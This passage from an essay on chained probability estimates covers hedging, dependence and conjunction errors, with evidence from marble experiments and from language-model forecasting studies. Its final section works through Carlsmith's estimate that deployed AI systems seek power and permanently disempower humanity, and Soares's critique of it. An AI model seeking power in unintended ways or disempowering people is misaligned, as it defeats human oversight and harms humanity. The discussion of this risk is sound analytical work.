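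- On each day n, condition the reasoner's probabilities on the first n statements. The resulting sequence of probabilities is also a logical inductor, for a theory that includes every statement on the list as an axiom.
- A logical inductor learns to believe any sequence of theorems that a program can generate quickly. Its probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the theorem's proof is.

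Every statement on the list is a theorem of the enlarged theory, so the second result can be applied to the list with its first item removed. It shows that the probability assigned on day n to statement n + 1, given the first n statements, approaches 1 as n grows. *Logical Induction* compares this kind of learning to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. Once enough of them have turned out to be true, Hardy begins to trust Ramanujan's later claims without proof.

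The theorem assumes that one efficient program generates all the statements, and it describes what happens in the long run, so it tells us little about a forecast with six stages. A short program can simply print any six statements, so the assumption rules out no list this short. The theorem also doesn't specify how many statements the reasoner must see before the conditional probabilities become high. Another result in the same paper shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we replace its probabilities on any finite number of days with whatever we like. It could therefore give terrible conditional probabilities for the first six statements.

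Conditional probabilities can approach 1 while the joint probability approaches zero, as happens with a uniform shared rate. For logical inductors, a separate theorem guarantees that, after unlimited time to think, the reasoner's probability that the first n statements are all true stays above some positive number, however large n is. *Logical Induction* contrasts this with treating the infinitely many axioms of set theory as independent coin flips, which would give them no chance of all being true. But the positive number could be extremely small, so the theorem supports coming to trust a source that keeps being right but doesn't determine how much a forecaster should raise the fourth or fifth probability.

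### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Kaufman tried to condition each step of his cryonics estimate on all the earlier ones, but Yudkowsky still used it as his worst example of the fallacy. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (Kaufman, 2011) lists about thirty things that could go wrong while someone is being frozen, kept frozen or revived, from paperwork mistakes to nuclear war. In a footnote, Kaufman gives an example of the conditioning. He estimates the risk that his cryonics company fails assuming society hasn't collapsed, because a collapse would make the company fail too.

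Kaufman adjusted some later steps for the success of earlier ones, reasoning that the cost of simulating a revived person should be low in any world that gets that far. But he may not have adjusted them enough. A commenter under Yudkowsky's text points out that Kaufman's figures gave him only about a 3 percent chance of being frozen and staying frozen. If that did happen, one possible explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. The commenter thinks this would lower nine of the ten probabilities of something going wrong during revival, though he accepts that adjusting for earlier success can sometimes raise the probability of a later failure.

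An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose cryonics has a 2 percent chance of becoming a large industry. Freezing and storage work 75 percent of the time if it does and 1.5 percent of the time if it doesn't, so their overall chance of working is about 3 percent. About half of the worlds where they work have a large industry. If revival then succeeds 40 percent of the time with a large industry and 10 percent without one, its unconditional probability is 10.6 percent, but its probability given successful storage is 25 percent. Multiplying by the unconditional figure makes the answer too low by a factor of 2.4. To avoid this error, Kaufman would have had to notice this possibility, and others like it, while judging thirty separate risks.

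In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman concedes that imagined surprises are hard to absorb, but most of his defence still holds. The concession gives a reason to suspect that his product is too low, but it doesn't show by how much or identify a wrong number. It also isn't a reason to guess the whole probability at once, because someone who does that has to imagine the same unfamiliar future, and nobody can see which part of it they have misjudged. Kaufman's list made one such mistake easy to find. When a reader pointed out that frozen bodies warm up slowly, he cut the risk of accidental thawing from 40 to 5 percent, which on its own raises the chance of success by a factor of about 1.6.

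Kaufman also denies that he was looking for reasons to reject cryonics. He says he wanted it to work, and that he set a threshold of 1 in 33 for signing up before he built the model. This answers the accusation of motivated scepticism but not the worry about conditioning, since a person can want a high answer and still adjust too little. Conversion funnels work, but that doesn't settle the worry either, because a business can observe its conditional probabilities instead of imagining them.

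### Combining hedging with dependence

An estimator can neglect dependence and also hedge. If we insert the unconditional probabilities into the understatement factor, it splits into two parts:

understatement factor = (p₁/s₁ × … × pₙ/sₙ) × (q₁/p₁ × … × qₙ/pₙ)

The first bracket measures the effect of hedging below the unconditional probabilities, and the second measures the effect of ignoring dependence. Each p appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the p's cancel, leaving the product of the ratios q/s.

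Suppose six steps have a true joint probability of 40 percent. Each has an unconditional probability of 0.8, but the estimator hedges and writes 0.7. Her product is 0.7⁶, or 11.8 percent, which is too low by a factor of 3.4. Without hedging, she would have got 0.8⁶, or 26.2 percent. Hedging contributes a factor of 26.2/11.8, or 2.2, and ignoring the dependence between steps contributes a factor of 40/26.2, or 1.5.

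Ratios separate the two errors better than percentage points do, because they don't depend on which error she corrects first. If she stops hedging first, her answer rises 14 points, from 11.8 to 26.2 percent, and conditioning adds another 14. If she conditions first, multiplying each stated probability by the correct q/p, her answer rises only 6 points, to 18.0 percent, and removing the hedge then adds 22. In either order, conditioning multiplies the answer by 1.5 and removing the hedge multiplies it by 2.2.

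Suppose the estimator conditions only partly, moving halfway from p to q, and doesn't hedge. Then s is above p, so the first bracket is below 1, as though she had been too bold. To avoid this, let v be her estimate before hedging. For each step, q/s is then (v/s) × (q/v), where v/s measures hedging and q/v measures insufficient conditioning.

For example, take the same six steps, with correct conditional probabilities rising from 0.8 to 0.9. The estimator moves halfway and arrives at values between 0.80 and 0.85, which multiply to 32.5 percent. She then hedges by multiplying their log-odds by 1/√3, and writes down numbers between 0.69 and 0.73. These multiply to 13.2 percent, which is too low by a factor of 3.0. Hedging accounts for 2.5 of this and insufficient conditioning for 1.2. Someone reading her estimate would see six numbers close to 0.7 and could easily conclude that she hadn't conditioned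 at all. (These calculations are again only illustrative.)

### Why the stated numbers don't reveal the cause

An outsider who sees 0.7 written six times knows that the product is 11.8 percent. All the rows in this table fit those numbers (arithmetic for illustration):

| Unconditional p of each step | True joint probability | Factor from hedging | Factor from dependence | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
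| 0.70 | 11.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.86 | 40% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 4.5 | 0.75 | 3.4 |

In the top row the estimator makes no mistake. In the bottom row no two steps ever fail together, so dependence makes the product too high, but severe hedging more than cancels this. Even if the outsider learned that the true joint probability was 40 percent, he could not rule out any of the last four rows. He would learn less from finding out whether the event happened.

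Even knowing the correct conditional probability q of every step might not show which error a person made. Linear shrinkage toward one half, with weight w, gives s = (1 − w)q + w/2. If each step's unconditional probability p is one half, this equals p + (1 − w)(q − p), which is partial conditioning with λ = 1 − w. In the example that began with six probabilities of one half, a person who conditions fully and then hedges with w = 0.5 writes the same six numbers as a person who conditions halfway and doesn't hedge, so both get 5.4 percent.

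When the unconditional probabilities are well above one half, hedging can push an estimate below the unconditional probability p, but conditioning too little can't. The difference is easiest to see at the first step, where there is nothing to condition on. If the correct probability there is 0.8 and the estimator writes 0.7, conditioning too little can't be the reason. But an outsider would need to know that 0.8 is correct, and he can't learn that from the estimator's list.

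## What experiments show about hedging, dependence and conjunctions

Experimenters can find out which of these mistakes people make by asking about events with known probabilities, such as draws from a box of marbles, or by comparing many forecasts with what happened.

### Hedging over boxes of marbles

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed 29 students in Basel five boxes of solid and striped marbles on a screen. The students watched 40 draws from each box, which matched the proportions in the box exactly. They then estimated the probability that a marble from a given box would be solid, or that it would be striped, and later repeated the whole exercise. Accurate answers raised their chance of a bonus.

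| Box | Solid: correct | Solid: average estimate | Striped: correct | Striped: average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Yellow | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Green | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Red | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Blue | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The students underestimated the probability of likely draws and overestimated that of unlikely ones, as the shrinkage models of hedging predict. Fitting the log-odds model to each average separately gives multipliers between 0.34 and 0.65, a range that includes the value of 1/√3 (about 0.58) used in the earlier worked examples. Someone who judged six independent steps the way these students judged the black box would get a product of 33 percent instead of 74 percent, too low by a factor of 2.2.

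The averages don't show why the students hedged their answers. They could have been cautious, or they could have misremembered the draws, as in Costello and Watts's memory model. A second experiment by Nilsson and colleagues points toward memory and learning. In that experiment, 41 students saw 100 draws from each of four boxes before each set of questions. For a box with 85 percent coloured marbles, one group's average estimate was 0.78 and the other's was 0.83. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the students seem to have hedged less when they had more information. Someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented event has no draws to watch, so the first experiment may be a better guide to how much they will hedge, and may even understate it.

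### Why the average of several forecasts is too cautious

A group's average forecast can be too close to the middle even if every member is perfectly calibrated. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) illustrate this in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate how likely it is to be the two-headed one.

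Each forecaster sees one flip, and it comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so the odds go from even to 2 to 1, and each forecaster correctly gives a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed. If they watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the best combined forecast. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the best combined forecast is 4/5, but averaging their forecasts still gives 2/3.

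The average is also wrong when the flips differ. The forecaster who sees tails knows the coin is fair and gives a probability of 0 that it is two-headed, while the other gives 2/3, so the average is 1/3. With separate flips, the coin is two-headed 80 percent of the time when the average is 2/3, and never when it is 1/3. Both averages are too close to one half, although neither forecaster has hedged.

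Extremizing moves the average forecast back toward 0 or 1. If two forecasters each saw heads on a separate flip, the right correction is to double the log-odds. If they watched the same flip, no correction is needed. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share, which can't be worked out from the forecasts alone because they are identical in both cases.

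Satopää and colleagues build a general model on this idea. It treats the evidence about an event as many small pieces, some for it and some against, and the event happens if the total is in favour. Each forecaster sees the total of only some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see a different quarter of the evidence, and both say 70 percent. The best combined forecast is then 90 percent (arithmetic for illustration). If they both see the same quarter, the best combined forecast stays at 70 percent.

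Forecasters had been extremizing averages for years without much of a theory. Satopää and colleagues trace versions of the technique back to 1978, and cite a 2014 study by Mellers and colleagues in which it improved group forecasts of international events. Such results are good evidence that averages are too cautious, but much weaker evidence that individuals hedge, because extremizing would also improve the average of forecasters who had different information and didn't hedge.

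The distinction affects chained estimates that pool opinions. Suppose an organisation asks several reviewers for the probability of each step, averages their answers and multiplies the averages. If the correct figure for each of six independent steps is 4/5 but the average is 2/3, the product is 8.8 percent instead of 26.2 percent, too low by a factor of about 3. Each reviewer may already be calibrated, so telling them to be bolder would be the wrong remedy.

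### The same correction helped one forecasting system and hurt another

Alur and colleagues say that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", and suspect that training on human ratings of their answers is the cause. In their system, several agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising agent looks into their disagreements and produces one probability. Finally, they extremize that probability, as described earlier, by multiplying its log-odds by √3, which is a form of *Platt scaling*. They report that simple extremizing is often enough to make forecasts much more accurate.

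A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same correction to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. They used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics, all released between May and July 2026 by ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The uncorrected forecasts scored 0.152, and the correction made the score 1.7 percent worse.

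This result rules out large, consistent hedging by GPT-5.1 on these questions, but the model may still hedge slightly. A multiplier of √3 turns a forecast of 0.70 into 0.81, which improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76 percent of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 74 percent of the time, the model is hedging slightly, but the correction overshoots and makes the expected score worse.

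Pooling may explain part of the disagreement. Alur and colleagues corrected a forecast that several agents had contributed to, and pooled forecasts tend to be too cautious for the reasons in the coin example. Yuan and colleagues corrected single runs. They also averaged ten runs on each question, which improved the Brier score by 6.6 percent, a gain that implies single runs on the same question typically scatter around their mean by roughly 10 percentage points. Near the middle of the scale, extremizing a single run magnifies this scatter along with any real information in the forecast.

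The instructions might also matter. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to be well calibrated and warned it that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. A warning like that might make a model hedge more, which would have left more hedging for the correction to remove. The 1.7 percent is also small, and they tested the corrected forecasts for statistical significance only against their own method, not against the uncorrected forecasts. These results support little more than the conclusion that √3 isn't a safe default.

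Language models can also be overconfident, at least about their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, each with an answer, and asked how confident they were that the answer was right. The conversation presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16, 18 or 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was presented as their own, depending on how the experimenters asked.

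Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute overconfidence mostly to the same stage of development that Alur and colleagues blame for hedging. On average, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the chat format added about 3 more. The two findings are compatible because judging whether one's own answer is right is a different task from judging whether a candidate will win an election. But "language models hedge" is too general a claim to justify correcting a model's chain of estimates. A model that proposes a step in an argument and then rates it may well rate it too highly.

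### Dependence between an agent's steps

Measuring dependence requires many attempts at the same kind of chain and a record of which steps succeeded. Lin and colleagues got both from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by choosing one action at a time. They ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, 512 times on 134 games, with up to 50 steps per run. A built-in planner can calculate how many steps remain to the goal from any position, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number.

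They then multiplied the unconditional success rates of the steps and compared the product with how often the agent had made no mistake so far:

| Steps | Product of unconditional rates | Actual rate without a mistake | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.0% | 62.2% | 1.27 |
| 50 | 13.9% | 27.4% | 1.97 |

The product was too low at every length beyond a few steps, though the difference per step was small. Over 20 steps, the product corresponds to an average success rate of 96.5 percent per step, and the actual figure to 97.7 percent.

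Some of this dependence arises because some games are harder than others. Over all games, the correlation between success at a step and success at all earlier steps was 0.079. When Lin and colleagues held difficulty fixed by comparing only repeated runs of the same game, the correlation fell to 0.035, with a margin of error from barely above zero to 0.067. So perhaps half of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty, and the rest from mistakes that make later mistakes more likely.

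The amount of dependence also varies with the definition of a step. Under the lenient rule, a step that achieves nothing still counts as correct. When Lin and colleagues required each step to make progress, the correlation within games rose to 0.395. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.265 under the strict rule and could not be distinguished from zero under the lenient one. Two people who divide the same task differently could therefore both measure dependence properly and get different results.

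Qwen also completed the chore in 10 percent of the runs in which it made at least one mistake. Even a correct joint probability for all the steps would leave out these successes, because they reached the goal by another route.

Lin and colleagues found much less dependence when they removed most of its sources. They joined unrelated questions, either school-level maths problems or trivia, into chains of four. A model answered each chain in one continuous conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. Errors were positively correlated only for maths problems in a shared conversation, and the correlation was weak (0.089). That result could be luck, because they tested four conditions without adjusting for the number of tests.

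These chains also show that overconfidence can cause much more error than dependence. The model stated a confidence for each answer, and multiplying those confidences gave a number far above the true rate of getting all four right. In the condition with the positive correlation, overconfidence about single answers contributed 47 percentage points to the error, compared with 5 from dependence. Lin and colleagues removed most of the error by training a simple statistical model to turn the same confidences into a forecast for the chain, even though that model still ignored dependence.

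In ALFWorld, the stated confidences were instead too low. Qwen's confidence in its current step was below the actual rate of correct steps at all 50 positions, by 22 percentage points near the start of a run and 31 near the end. Multiplying compounds this shortfall. In a hypothetical run of ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success but a stated confidence of 73 percent, the product is 4 percent instead of 60. The lenient rule probably exaggerates the shortfall, since it counts harmless actions as correct, and low confidence in such an action may be justified if the action isn't useful. Still, the two experiments suggest that the error in the stated numbers is often larger than the error from dependence, and that its direction depends on the task.

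### Forecasts that don't move as a run goes wrong

Lin and colleagues also asked agents, at every step, for the probability that the whole task would succeed, which is a direct forecast that involves no multiplication. They tested an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, and allowed it six steps per question.

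At the first step, the agent's average forecast was 17 percentage points below its actual success rate. This underestimate steadily turned into an overestimate, which reached 32 points by the sixth step. This happened because the success rate fell, not because the agent grew more confident. Its forecasts averaged about 49 percent at the first step and about 45 percent at the sixth. The agent answered 66 percent of all the questions correctly, but only 2 of the 15 that took it to the sixth step. Most runs ended after three steps, so reaching the sixth was a sign of trouble that the agent's forecasts barely reflected.

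The same drift appeared with other models and in longer tasks. The table shows the average forecast of final success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

| Task and model | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 | +29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 forecasts. Two of the four models began underconfident and the other two overconfident, but all became much more overconfident over time.

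This error resembles the failure to condition that makes chained products too low, because in both cases the forecaster gives too little weight to what has happened so far. In a typical chain, reaching step six makes success at the remaining steps look more likely, so a forecaster who neglects it gives too low an estimate. In HotpotQA it made success look less likely, so the agents' estimates were too high. The events the agents neglected had actually happened, and people, at least, seem to find real events easier to use than imagined ones.

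### People judge conjunctions too high

A *conjunction* is the event that two or more things all happen. Psychologists have studied conjunctions since Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned about social justice. People tend to rank "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". She can't be more likely to be both, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. It seems to contradict the claim that people who multiply get answers that are too low.

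Nilsson and colleagues measured the size of the error as well as its frequency. Their students judged the probability of single marbles and of pairs, such as a solid marble from the red box and a solid one from the green box. The draws were independent, so the correct answer for a pair was the product of the two probabilities. On average, the students' answers for pairs were 18 percentage points too high. After 40 more draws from each box, they ranked the pairs more accurately, but their answers were still 17 points too high. About half the time, they gave a pair a higher probability than one of its two parts.

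According to Nilsson and colleagues, more experience didn't help with the overestimates because the problem lies in how people combine two probabilities. They think most people take a weighted average, with most of the weight on the smaller one. If the smaller one gets a weight of 0.8, marbles with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.80 give 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80, or 0.56, when the correct answer is 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.40. For 14 of the 19 students who answered consistently in the first round, this rule predicted their answers better than multiplication did.

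In the second experiment, half the students had an easier task because their own estimates for the single boxes stayed on the screen. Their average overestimate was 8 points, compared with 20 for those who had to rely on memory. But not everyone who could see their estimates benefited. By the last round, eight of these 20 students hardly ever rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts, while six did so more than 90 percent of the time, evidently because they didn't multiply the estimates.

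Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people on the internet about real possibilities, such as an economic upturn and the re-election of President Obama, rather than about marbles or the fictional Linda. In each of 16 problems, participants gave probabilities for two events and for both together. The first event made the second more likely in half of the problems and less likely in the other half. The researchers had checked this in advance with other people.

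For nine of the 16 problems, the average probability for both events was higher than the average for one of them alone. The averages for another problem avoid this error but are still absurd. Participants gave an average of 39 percent to a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, 27 percent to a substantial decrease in terrorism over the same period, and 26 percent to both. These averages imply that terrorism has a 67 percent chance of decreasing substantially if there is a nuclear attack, and about a 2 percent chance if there isn't.

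Whether the first event made the second more or less likely seems to have made very little difference to how far answers were from the product of the two probabilities. The average answers were 2.2 times the product when the first event made the second less likely, and 2.1 times the product when it made the second more likely. In the first case, the correct probability of both events had to be below the product. These ratios come from the averages for each problem, so individual participants may have done better or worse. Khemlani and colleagues explain such answers by an intuitive process that splits the difference between the two probabilities, regardless of how the events are related.

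The result contrasts with Zhao and colleagues' election experiment, where students who supposed that Clinton had won one state barely changed their estimate for another. People may adjust far too little when they have to suppose one event and judge the next, but when they judge both events at once, their answers imply a huge upward adjustment, even if the adjustment should be downward.

### How the same person can be too high and too low

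The conjunction experiments study people who combine probabilities in their heads, and who can average them when they should multiply. A chained estimate avoids that mistake because the probabilities are multiplied explicitly. The remaining errors are in the inputs, and for likely steps they mostly lower the answer.

As an illustration, suppose a person hedges each probability down from 0.90 to 0.82 in the earlier example of six independent steps. If she multiplies the six numbers, she gets 30 percent, which is 23 points below the correct 53 percent. If she instead judges the whole chain at once by averaging the steps, she gets 82 percent, which is 29 points too high.

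When all steps are equally probable, averaging their probabilities gives the upper Fréchet bound, which is the correct answer if the steps are perfectly dependent. The average stays the same however many steps there are, while the product shrinks, so the gap between them widens as the list grows. Someone whose product is far below her gut feeling therefore can't tell from the gap alone which of the two is wrong. In the example, both are wrong, and the true probability lies between them.

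### Multiplying compared with judging the whole

The marble data allow a rough test of which method is better. Take the boxes with 85 and 65 percent coloured marbles in the second experiment. The students who relied on memory gave them average probabilities of 0.78 and 0.62. Multiplying these averages gives:

| Outcome of the two draws | Correct | Product of the average estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Both coloured | 0.55 | 0.48 |
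| Only the first coloured | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only the second coloured | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Neither coloured | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The product for the likeliest outcome is too low and the product for the least likely is too high, as expected if the students hedged. But no product is off by more than 7 points, while the same students' direct answers for pairs were too high by 20 points on average. The products also add up to 1, as the probabilities of four exclusive outcomes should. Multiplying was clearly more accurate than asking directly, but the test favored it because averaging over students hides individual errors, there are only two steps, and the draws really are independent.

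Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks with dependent steps and known outcomes. At each point in a run, they scored two forecasts of final success: the agent's direct forecast, and the product of its confidences in the steps taken so far. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the direct forecast had a Brier score of 0.251 and the product had 0.226 (lower is better). On ALFWorld, the scores were 0.300 and 0.221. With Gemini, the two forecasts scored almost the same.

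This result only partly supports multiplying. The product covers only the steps so far, so on HotpotQA it began far above the success rate, and it later fell below it. Its advantage is that it falls as a run gets longer, and long runs usually fail. But a simple formula based only on the number of steps taken did about as well on HotpotQA, with a Brier score of 0.228, and much better on ALFWorld, with 0.168, so the agents' confidences may have added nothing useful beyond a count of the steps.

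In none of these experiments did people split an unprecedented event into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, so that researchers could compare the product with a direct estimate and with what happened. Such a test would need many questions, with some forecasters multiplying and others judging the whole event. ForecastBench already includes questions on whether combinations of events will happen, so researchers could run a version of this test with language models fairly cheaply.

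## The arithmetic applied to published estimates about AI

Nobody can yet check an estimate of what AI will have done by 2070, but the arithmetic can show how much hedging and ignoring dependence between premises might have lowered it. Carlsmith's 5 percent is the best estimate to work through because he gave a number for every premise and answered one of his sharpest critics point by point. A dozen reviewers also commented on his report, and most gave their own numbers.

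### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His premises for 2070 are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 percent).
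2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Alignment is hard. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
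6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Each number after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith formally multiplies the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. He also explains how the conditioning affects his estimates, writing for example that, for the fourth premise, assuming the second and third raises the chance of serious failures a lot.

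The fifth number is good evidence that he didn't simply ignore the earlier premises. AI systems could hardly disempower humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage, so the fifth premise is almost never true unless the fourth is. On his figures, the unconditional probability of the fifth premise is therefore not much above 5.4 percent, the chance that the first five premises are all true. If he had ignored the earlier premises, he would have written a number close to that instead of 40 percent.

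Carlsmith acknowledges that he may still have conditioned too little on earlier premises. He warns that it can be hard to imagine updating on them, and that if people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, adding premises will lower the answer. As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. If this reluctance had lowered the six-premise product much, the three-premise product should have been higher, but it was slightly lower. The check is weak because he had got used to his original numbers and tried to make the versions agree.

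He also asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total above 10 percent without saying which premises' probabilities had changed.

The newest figure, from Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is a vaguer "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. It has no deadline and doesn't depend on the six premises, so it isn't a direct update of the 5 percent.

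### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks 5 percent is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives the three premises of the shorter version 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He accepts that much of the gap reflects disagreement about AI, but also blames the method. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worries that Carlsmith's probabilities are "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". He also objects that Carlsmith splits catastrophe, but not survival, into steps that must all happen.

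However, the 1-in-2ⁿ argument also implies that if Carlsmith had written middling numbers out of habit, his three-premise answer would be about eight times his six-premise answer. The two are almost equal. He may have adjusted one set of numbers to match the other, but then a view about the total, and not just a wish to look uncertain about each step, shaped at least one set.

Soares suspects himself of the same bias. He guessed that his own numbers for the six-premise version would multiply to less than 77 percent. He then quickly chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He takes the gap as a sign that he hadn't raised the later probabilities enough to account for success at the early stages.

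Hedging or insufficient conditioning would produce a gap like this, but so would rounding. Soares chose the six numbers to the nearest five percentage points. For illustration, if his 90, 95 and 95 stood for 92, 97 and 97, and the two 95s in the shorter version stood for 93, both versions would give 74 percent. He had also predicted the result before he picked the numbers, which makes the exercise a poor test.

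### How far the two errors could move the 5 percent

The table compares the two men's estimates. The middle column extremizes Carlsmith's numbers, multiplying their log-odds by √3, the correction that helped one forecasting system and slightly hurt another (the calculations from here to the end of this subsection are arithmetic for illustration):

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith, extremized | Soares | Soares divided by Carlsmith |
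|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 75% | 85% | 1.31 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 92% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 33% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 75% | 95% | 1.46 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 33% | 95% | 2.38 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 99% | 100% | 1.05 |
| All six | 5.1% | 5.6% | 69% | 13.4 |

Extremizing the estimates to correct for hedging toward one half hardly changes the answer. It raises the probabilities of the four likely premises but lowers the two at 40 percent, and the effects nearly cancel. A stronger correction could not raise the product above 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, even if it made the four likely premises certain.

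The third and fifth premises together account for a factor of 5.3 in the gap between the two estimates, and the other four account for a factor of 2.5. If Carlsmith raised both from 40 to 95 percent and changed nothing else, his product would be 29 percent, which is nearly six times his original answer but still far from 77 percent.

If all six of his numbers were unconditional, which he says they are not, dependence between the steps could raise the joint probability to no more than 40 percent, the smallest of the six.

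The same limit applies if Carlsmith made both errors. Hedging toward one half can't have lowered his figure for the fifth premise, so his figure before hedging would have been at most 40 percent. If he also conditioned too little, that earlier figure lies between the premise's unconditional and conditional probabilities, so the smaller of those two is also at most 40 percent. The whole chain can't be more likely than either of them. Correcting both errors could therefore multiply his answer several times over, but it couldn't raise it from 5 percent to 69 or 77 percent. To reach those figures, he would have to change his mind about the evidence on at least one of these two premises.

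This argument assumes that Carlsmith hedged toward one half, but he might have hedged toward a lower number. He writes that he tried to allow "hazily" for two general doubts, that detailed visions of the future of this type usually turn out to be wrong and that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are unusually worried about it. If he lowered the probability of all six premises because of the same doubt, he counted that doubt six times. Taking a tenth off each of six numbers nearly halves their product.

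The first doubt should also weaken at later premises. Soares points out that if the future follows the first one or two stages that someone named in advance, the reasoning behind those stages was probably at least partly right. A general suspicion of detailed forecasts might therefore justify a lower probability for the first premise, but it gives much less reason to lower the fifth. The report doesn't say how much Carlsmith subtracted or from which premises, so a reader can't reverse the adjustment.

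### What Carlsmith concedes and what he disputes

Carlsmith's main reply is that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning they need many separate things to be true. His example is a prediction that on the next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone assessing that prediction should split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. He sees no general rule against using many stages, and thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are separate.

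He adds that a good formulation states a common cause as a separate premise. If Trump's chances in 2016 depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should have estimated the probability that he was, while allowing that he could win even if he wasn't. Carlsmith thinks the AI argument needs at least three separate claims: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He rejects the suggestion that a three-premise version is artificially long.

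He names three possible common causes behind his premises: AI capabilities might rise very fast or in one place, civilisation might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff in general". But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and either when advanced AI arrives or how well institutions respond. He thinks those premises are linked mostly through what early successes would teach him about whom to trust.

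Carlsmith's most important concession concerns the fifth premise. Soares argues that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, the fourth and fifth premises describe nearly the same event. Carlsmith replied that he felt some sympathy for this argument and had been thinking about revising the fifth probability to reflect a greater correlation between the two. As an illustration, raising it from 40 to 80 percent would by itself bring the product to 10.3 percent. His later estimate was above 10 percent, but he hasn't said that this was the reason.

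The concession suggests that his original estimate gave too little weight to dependence. But probability theory can't determine how closely the two premises are linked, because that depends on AI systems and institutions. Soares expects governments to waste any warning they get. He cites Covid-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicts that the world still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thought an AI disaster that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and extreme international pressure. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he doesn't expect one, because an AI system would need to be dangerous within a very narrow range to cause one.

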